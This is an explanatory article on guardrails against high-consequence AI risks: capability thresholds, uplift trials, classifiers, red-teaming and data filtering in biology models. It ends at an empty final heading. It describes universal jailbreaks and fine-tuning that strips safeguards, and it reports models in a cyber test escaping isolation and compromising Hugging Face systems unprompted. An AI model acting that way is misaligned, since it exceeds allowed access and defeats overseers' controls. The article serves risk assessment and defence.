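# Guardrails against high-consequence AI risks: what they consist of and how to judge whether they are enough

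## What a risk-specific safeguard is

A safeguard, or guardrail, is a measure that lowers the chance or the size of one named harm from artificial intelligence. A high-consequence risk is one whose worst outcome is catastrophic for society, even if that outcome is unlikely, such as mass casualties, the failure of a power grid or other critical infrastructure, or AI systems acting beyond human control. Many other harms from AI are common and limited, such as a chatbot giving someone bad tax advice. Most of the concern about high-consequence risks is about general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The same knowledge of biology that lets such a model help a vaccine researcher could help someone who wants to spread disease, so developers cannot simply remove the dangerous knowledge.

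A risk-specific safeguard has four parts: an actor who might cause harm, the harm itself, a point where the measure interrupts the path between them, and a test of success. One example is a filter meant to stop people without laboratory training from getting a model's help with a biological weapon. It passes its test if skilled attackers fail to defeat it in a set number of hours, so people can check whether the filter works. Public discussion of these risks often starts instead from principles such as "AI should be safe". Hardly anyone disagrees with that principle, but it lacks these four parts, so two people can disagree about whether the same model is safe and have no agreed way of finding out who is right.

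Companies have sorted the harms into a few domains in their safety frameworks, published documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven list chemical or biological weapons, and ten list cyberattacks. Eight list a danger from increasingly autonomous AI, under names ranging from "loss of control" to "AI self-improvement". These names differ somewhat in meaning. For example, a system that automates AI research might stay obedient, and the worry is that AI would then progress too fast for anyone to oversee.

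There are real cases in all three domains. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. These cases are evidence that people attempt such misuse, but much weaker evidence of how close they would have come to succeeding. For AI acting beyond control, OpenAI described an example in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is better evidence of what the models could do than of what an ordinary customer would have encountered.

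### One risk, from principle to release

To turn a principle such as "prevent misuse in biology" into something testable, a developer first writes down a threat pathway, which is the sequence of steps by which a given actor, or an AI system itself, could cause a given harm. For example, a small group with some scientific schooling and no experience of weapons would need knowledge, materials, successful laboratory work, and a way to use the result. A chatbot would mainly help with the knowledge and with the advice a beginner needs when the work goes wrong. A state weapons programme follows a different pathway because it already employs experts, so a measure that stops beginners might not slow it at all.

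The developer then asks about uplift, which is how much having the AI system increases someone's chance of causing harm. To use invented numbers, if one attempt in a hundred would succeed without the model and three in a hundred with it, the uplift is two in a hundred. Nobody can run the experiment that would measure this, so developers measure the model's abilities instead. They set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021.

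The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Risk also depends on factors that model tests cannot measure, such as how many people would try to cause harm. Capability tests are also often inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The decision to act on that uncertainty was a policy choice rather than a measurement.

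Suppose the developer then chooses a classifier as the safeguard. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. It interrupts the pathway at the knowledge step but doesn't restrict access to the materials or the laboratory.

To test the safeguard, the developer hires a red team to try to defeat it. The team most wants to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that makes a model answer almost any request its safeguards should block. Once one person discovers such a technique, thousands can copy it. Test results also depend heavily on how long the attackers have. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure is not specific to biology, but it shows how a test can mislead.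 If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7 percent would produce that result, and a test that allowed only one attempt would have made the safeguard look 93 percent effective.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In the invented example, a classifier that denies the model's help in three out of four attempts cuts the average uplift from 2 in 100 to 0.5 in 100. To estimate the residual risk, the developer would still have to multiply that uplift by the number of attempts and the harm each could do. The average may overstate the classifier's benefit, because the people most able to get around it could be the ones most able to do the laboratory work. Some of the people it blocks will also turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, including to remove the safeguards.

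Finally, a decision-maker compares the residual risk with a risk threshold, which is the most expected harm they will accept from a system. They may also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If the risk is too high, the developer can strengthen the safeguard, offer the model to fewer people, or hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice divides the whole procedure into two stages. Developers first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing can inform that judgement, but how much risk is acceptable depends on what people value and who bears the harm.

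### How the approach developed

Much of this chain had been written down by early 2023. While the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, it said that high-level principles on catastrophic risks still needed to be translated into guidance people could act on. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues drafted such guidance in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) and revised it in February 2023, after NIST had released the first version of its framework.

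The guidance recommends that teams list "misuse cases", ways in which an attacker or an ordinary user could cause harm with the system, at every major stage of the system's life, with security staff taking part. For rating harms, it uses a five-level scale, from very low to very high, taken from NIST's existing guide to information-security risk. It adds factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society, such as one model's failure spreading through many essential services at once, or large harms from a badly specified goal. It also advises against dropping a scenario merely because assessors cannot yet estimate its probability.

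For the most general models, Barrett and colleagues also suggested thresholds of unacceptable risk, gradual release, and off-switches for data centres, possibly installed before training begins. They said developers should consider limiting each increase in the computing power used in training to a factor of three, and test after each increase. Most of this was in a proposed roadmap for later versions, because they thought it needed more research. They acknowledged a weakness in the approach. Where a risk could not be measured, they settled for processes that someone could document and check, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed the steps without learning whether the danger went down.

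This work continued at Berkeley with *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the kind of dedicated guide that the earlier paper had asked for. A further profile in February 2026 covered AI agents, as PPC Land reported in *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

The UK government took up similar ideas in October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine processes for companies building the most capable models. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", contains most of the chain described above: assess the risk, fix thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready.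 The thresholds were to be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The government doubted that this was fully achievable, because the science of evaluation was too young to produce tests that would reliably catch every identified risk. It therefore advised companies to consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts as well. It described the nine processes as a potential menu and did not require companies to adopt any of them.

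At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies made their own promises. The UK government announced on 21 May 2024, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that they would publish safety frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. The text of the pledge, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, also requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds. But each company chooses its own, so the strictness of its promise to stop depends on where it sets them.

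Ministers at Seoul seemed to want something more uniform. Their countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These might cover help with chemical or biological weapons and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight. By December 2025 four more companies had joined the pledge and twelve had published frameworks, by METR's count. Agreement on how much risk is too much has been slower. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the handling of AI risk. The first was the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

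### The kinds of safeguard

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), August 2026) maps five safeguard practices, listed in the first five rows of the table below. It does not cover the last two rows.

| Kind of safeguard | What people do | Where it interrupts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developers remove dangerous material before training | Before the model learns it |
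| Post-training | Developers train the model further, for instance to refuse dangerous requests | When someone asks |
| Monitoring | Developers look for signs of dangerous use, often with classifiers | During or after use |
| Access control | Developers limit who can use which abilities | Before someone reaches the ability |
| Evaluation before release | Developers or outside testers measure dangerous abilities | At the decision to release |
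| Barriers outside the AI system | Others guard the remaining steps, as when DNA manufacturers screen orders | Between advice and physical harm |
| Safeguards on agents | Developers and users limit, watch and stop what an AI system does | Between the system's choice and its effect |

Evaluation differs from the other safeguards in this list because measuring a danger does not block anything. It lowers risk only if the result changes what the developer does next, so GovAI classes it as a governance measure that informs the release decision and the design of the other safeguards. Filtering aims to limit what a model can do, while post-training mostly changes what it tends to do and leaves the ability in place.

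GovAI limited its map to misuse by non-state actors and to technical measures, which explains both gaps. Barriers outside the AI system matter because gaining a dangerous capability is only the first of the three stages of misuse in an earlier GovAI framework, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) likewise treats societal measures as a complement to technical ones in biology. Unlike a safeguard built into a model, a check on DNA orders works the same way whichever model the customer consulted, including an open-weight one with its refusals removed, but it does nothing against a cyberattack.

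Agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages. Safeguards on agents address harm that may come from the system itself, with no ill-meaning user involved. A companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, sets out ten principles for managing this risk, including least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight. Barrett and colleagues had already recommended least privilege and off-switches for general-purpose models, when few such models had much ability to act. These are still principles in the sense used above, and a developer has to specify a system, harm and test for each before anyone can say whether it holds.

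Developers usually combine several kinds of safeguard so that if one fails, another may still work, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report calls defence-in-depth. The gain depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attempts. Two safeguards that each stop 90 percent of attempts would together let through 1 percent if their failures were unrelated, but 10 percent if the same trick defeats both. Testing each safeguard alone cannot distinguish these cases, which is one reason developers also test them in combination, as the Frontier Model Forum describes.

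## Deciding when a safeguard is needed

Strong safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so developers do not put them on every model. Companies with safety frameworks mostly follow "if-then" rules: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further. To write such a rule, someone has to decide which abilities matter, and that depends on the steps of the threat pathway.

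### From pathway to threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists steps towards a new biological weapon, including designing the agent, checking that it works, preparing it for use and spreading it. For each step, an analyst asks what stops people today and whether a model could remove that obstacle. An attacker has to complete every step, so help with the steps where most people fail matters much more than help with the easy ones.

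The developer bases the threshold on the steps where AI help would matter, and has to state whom the model would help and how much. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. The weapon need not be new. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. Anthropic has in mind a team that has recent PhDs and millions of dollars, and would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

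OpenAI's lower biological threshold, called High, also concerns novices and known threats. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the top level, called Critical, in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks "without human intervention". The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. This threshold does not mention novices because the model could complete the whole pathway itself. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

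Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by outcome. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the first biological threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The cyber threshold has much the same form. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than a list of abilities is, but no test of a model alone can measure it, so the company still has to infer it from the model's abilities.

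A threshold depends on its baseline as well as its wording. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's higher threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed date keeps the threshold from drifting. If developers compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, a very dangerous model could seem to add no risk.

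The safeguards required once a threshold is reached also differ. At its lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers, red-teaming, controls on which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, and security for the model's parameters. At its higher threshold, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches High before releasing it. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

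### Question tests and agent tasks

The easiest way to get evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is to test it with written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, skills that are useful both to ordinary virologists and to someone making a dangerous virus, though it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The model scored about 61 percent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio used a version of the model with the biological classifiers switched off and excluded any questions it refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

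Scores from different reports are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives another new model's results on only the text questions, because 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. In the same report, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on a related test about human pathogens, so that test is of little use for ranking them.

A low score on a written troubleshooting test can help rule out the danger, because a model that cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to rescue a beginner's experiment. A high score does not show that the model would help a beginner. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know which details to mention or notice when the answer is wrong. Models now score so far above the expert baseline that the test is of little use for ruling out the danger.

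Agent tasks are longer and require more independence, because the model has to choose its next step, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a route into it. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Such a test comes close to the harm itself, since a real cyberattack also consists of commands sent to computers. But one simulated network is much less than the "many" real critical systems in OpenAI's definition.

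Agent tasks in biology leave out the physical laboratory. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, the firm Sequitur Research simulated a laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, with no human steering after the start. The work would take several weeks. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for how much uplift in this test would be concerning (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Without a threshold, the result can inform someone's judgement but cannot trigger an if-then rule.

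### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One had AI tools blocked, and the other could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

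The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to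 2.62. The models may have helped modestly or not at all, but a tenfold effect looks very unlikely for these models and users.

One explanation for the low numbers was that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which text cannot teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But a reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), found another cause. This joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method of joining them. A model with enough information should have been able to solve this part.

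The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person used in their last attempt and found that only 29 of the 56 had a combination and method that could have worked. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so a lack of hands-on skill explains fewer of the failures than it first appeared to. Counting only those 29 people, the success rate in the hands-on part rises from 21 percent (12 in 56) to 41 percent (12 in 29). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

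The 41 percent is probably too high for the average participant. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The reanalysis gives a reason to expect more uplift from the newer models but does not measure it, so a new trial would have to confirm the increase.

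AISI's findings are more worrying than those of the original trial. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those using only the internet. Odds are not the same as chances, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, to use an invented figure, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. AISI also reported that, in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It did not give success rates for that work and said it hoped to publish more. The link with heavier use could also arise because determined people both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues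 looked for a similar link in the cell-growing task and did not find one.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different steps. Question tests measure whether a model knows the answer. AISI's planning experiment adds a beginner who has to get that answer out of the model, and the trial by Hong and colleagues adds weeks of physical work in which one wrong choice can ruin the result. Success should be lower at each stage. The results from AISI and the trial agree fairly well where they cover similar work. AISI found that models still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, and Rodriguez and colleagues found the damaging mistakes in DNA assembly. The question scores from late 2026 also come from much newer models than those in the trial, so comparing the two exaggerates the gap between knowledge and practice.

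### Acting without proof

By the time a trial produces results, the models it tested are old. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended, and two new models came out while it was running. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can instead use question tests, agent tasks and expert opinion, but these may give conflicting results.

Developers have added safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Leaving out a needed safeguard could contribute to mass deaths, and no developer can take back advice that a model has already given. Adding an unnecessary safeguard is a less serious mistake, because it costs money and frustrates some biologists but the developer can remove the safeguard later.

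OpenAI has applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. On one hacking exercise, its models' scores rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November. In December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. Acting on preliminary results while testing continued, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

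Anthropic took the same approach to its lower biological threshold in 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, it considered Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed that threshold, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time. In the September 2026 system card for the later Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the threshold too. No published trial had shown that beginners could make a weapon with either model.

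In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2", but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Two experts in pandemic science directly tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for one part of the higher danger. They tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards, and concluded that it was weak at this. Turner reports that they used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the well-funded teams in Anthropic's definition.

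### Rules for specialised biological tools

These company thresholds apply to general-purpose models. Scientists also use specialised AI tools for biology, for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate. Malicious users could use them to engineer a virus that escapes immunity or could cause a pandemic, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. A threshold about people with undergraduate degrees fits these tools badly, because trained scientists are best able to use them.

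In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report from December, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) propose a separate set of if-then rules. The rules set risk thresholds for particular hazardous capabilities and match each capability with policy responses, including preparations that policymakers can make before any tool reaches the threshold. A hypothetical rule might require a developer to check users' identities once its tool could reliably predict which mutations would let a virus escape existing vaccines. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that current governance cannot respond in near real time when a new hazard appears. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also strongly supported rules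 with concrete triggers and responses fixed in advance.

Such rules may be easier to make precise than the rules for chatbots, since a specialised tool usually does one thing that people can measure. They could be harder to apply, because academic groups publish many of these tools openly and company safety frameworks do not cover them. General-purpose models may also weaken limits on access to a tool if they can rebuild it from its paper. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, and in some cases the results exceeded the published ones.

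There may still be time to write the rules before they are needed. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes another RAND report's lead author as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### Too vague, or too late?

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave much to the judgment of the company that applies them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described capability thresholds as "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In the new policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

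A company can also change a threshold's wording as its models approach it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its higher biological threshold. The earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the new one requires that a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called this a clarification. The new threshold is more specific but also seems harder to meet. A model that gave such a team substantial help without replacing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 after this change.

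Thresholds can also trigger safeguards too late, because a developer may discover an ability only after the model has it. When OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, some of its work with the model did not yet meet the security rules for that level. Developers can reduce this problem by planning for the next level before a model reaches it, as OpenAI did for High.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi defends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a response. In 2023, after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, Panjabi had to decide whether to alert the president. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They checked hospital data, found no unusual rise in cases and did not raise the alarm. For AI, one of his triggers is evidence that someone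 without advanced training used it to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgement. Another is an order to a DNA manufacturer for a dangerous sequence designed by AI.

These triggers are easier to observe than "significant help", but by the time of the DNA order, someone might already be attempting an attack. Panjabi's first trigger is also open to argument. AISI's novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but people could disagree about whether those tasks used to need an expert. If developers wait until nobody can disagree, they might have to wait for an attack, so a vague threshold that makes them act early is better than a precise one they can confirm only afterwards.

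This argument is strongest at the lower biological threshold, where developers already have classifiers and other safeguards and can add them when they only suspect a model has crossed it. At the higher threshold, precaution costs much more. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at that level would probably require security that could stop even well-resourced attackers, and the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The more a safeguard costs, the more reason a company has to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than developers, ultimately judge whether the argument for a model's safety is good enough.

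## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

The earliest safeguard a developer can add is data filtering, which means removing dangerous documents from a model's pretraining data before training starts. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a general-purpose model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the filter works, a jailbreak can extract little dangerous knowledge, and someone who steals the model gets a copy that lacks that knowledge too.

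### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, describes one filter in detail. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, AISI and the research group EleutherAI, wanted models to have ordinary knowledge of biology but none that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The first filter was a blocklist of terms that often appear in dangerous documents. A program searched every document for these terms and put any document with fewer than two of them straight into the training set. This cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining documents with very little computation. But a word search also flags a lot of harmless text, since a leaflet about washing your hands may mention pathogens too.

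The second step is a classifier that reads the documents the blocklist flagged. The researchers trained theirs on almost 200,000 examples labelled by experts and a language model. It estimates the probability that a document is dangerous, and the developer removes every document above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off removes more dangerous text but also more harmless biology. Because the classifier reads only flagged documents, it used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

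The developer then trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained on all the documents. The developer has to test both models for the dangerous knowledge, which the first model should lack, and for general knowledge, which should be the same in both.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. In pretraining, they removed the 8.42 percent of documents that the blocklist flagged. They then varied the filter in a shorter final stage that uses higher-quality text. A strong filter again removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 9.36 percent of the documents in that stage. A weaker filter used the classifier and removed 4.96 percent, which the researchers replaced with biology documents the classifier had approved.

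The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the prompt left out the answer options, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Their scores on general knowledge tests did not fall.

### Why open-weight models need it most

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. None of this protects an open-weight model, because users can leave out the classifiers that block requests and remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post argues that suppressing knowledge in these ways is plausible only where users must go through a service the developer monitors.

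The developer also cannot fix a mistake later, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder reported that AISI said the growing hacking abilities of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". OpenAI took account of this when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it tested them both as they were and after training them to be as capable as possible in biology, because an outsider could train them the same way.

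Unlearning is another way to take knowledge out of a model. The developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly on the dangerous topic. This takes much less computation than starting again and can begin as soon as someone notices a problem. But the knowledge mostly seems to stay in the model in a suppressed form. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (small updates to the model's parameters) can consistently undo existing methods of this general kind. They compared their filters with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topic.

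### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific text about the removed topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards did.

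The filter gave much less protection when the researchers put the dangerous text in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and gave the model the summary with the question. Filtered models did well on this test because they could still read and reason about biology. This weakness matters more as models get better at searching the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood both the text and fine-tuning.

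Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. When other research teams filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, like the details of a laboratory method, which appear in only a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

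In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper's claims are more cautious, with the concession that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred could almost certainly run thousands. The models were also small and fairly weak, and the tests used multiple-choice questions rather than laboratory work.

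### Models of proteins and genomes

Two later studies tested filtering on specialised biological models, which their developers typically release with open weights. The more thorough study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), came from AISI and several universities. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns the patterns in proteins, with and without proteins from viruses in the training data. They did this at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured, for example, how well each version could fill in hidden parts of a protein and predict the effects of mutations, since a model like this does not answer questions.

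At first, the filter worked as intended. On the first task, filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on other proteins, and the loss on viral proteins was greater in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, compared with 99 percent for other proteins. But the loss fell mostly on retroviruses, the family on which unfiltered models did best, and mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed.

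Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. That may be optimistic. If the cost rose in proportion to size, which nobody has shown, restoring a model a hundred times as large would cost up to about $8,000, and an organised group could afford that.

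The other study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model of genomes. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. With less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, the model learned to predict the genomes of a virus species it had never seen, because the fine-tuning data included that species' close relatives. It did much worse on viruses that were more distantly related to those in the fine-tuning data.

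Wei and colleagues also found signs that filtering had left some of the knowledge in Evo 2. Without fine-tuning the model, they trained a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to use the model's internal activity to predict how mutations would affect a virus. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.16 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was roughly the same as the result for an unfiltered version of ESM-2.

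This second finding is weaker than it sounds. The same method scored about two-thirds as high with an ordinary chat model that was not trained on genomes, so some of the signal probably came from the examples used to train the probe. ESM-2 is also a weak baseline because it does relatively poorly on viral proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues note. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later article by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, described Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily today.

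### Why the results seem to conflict

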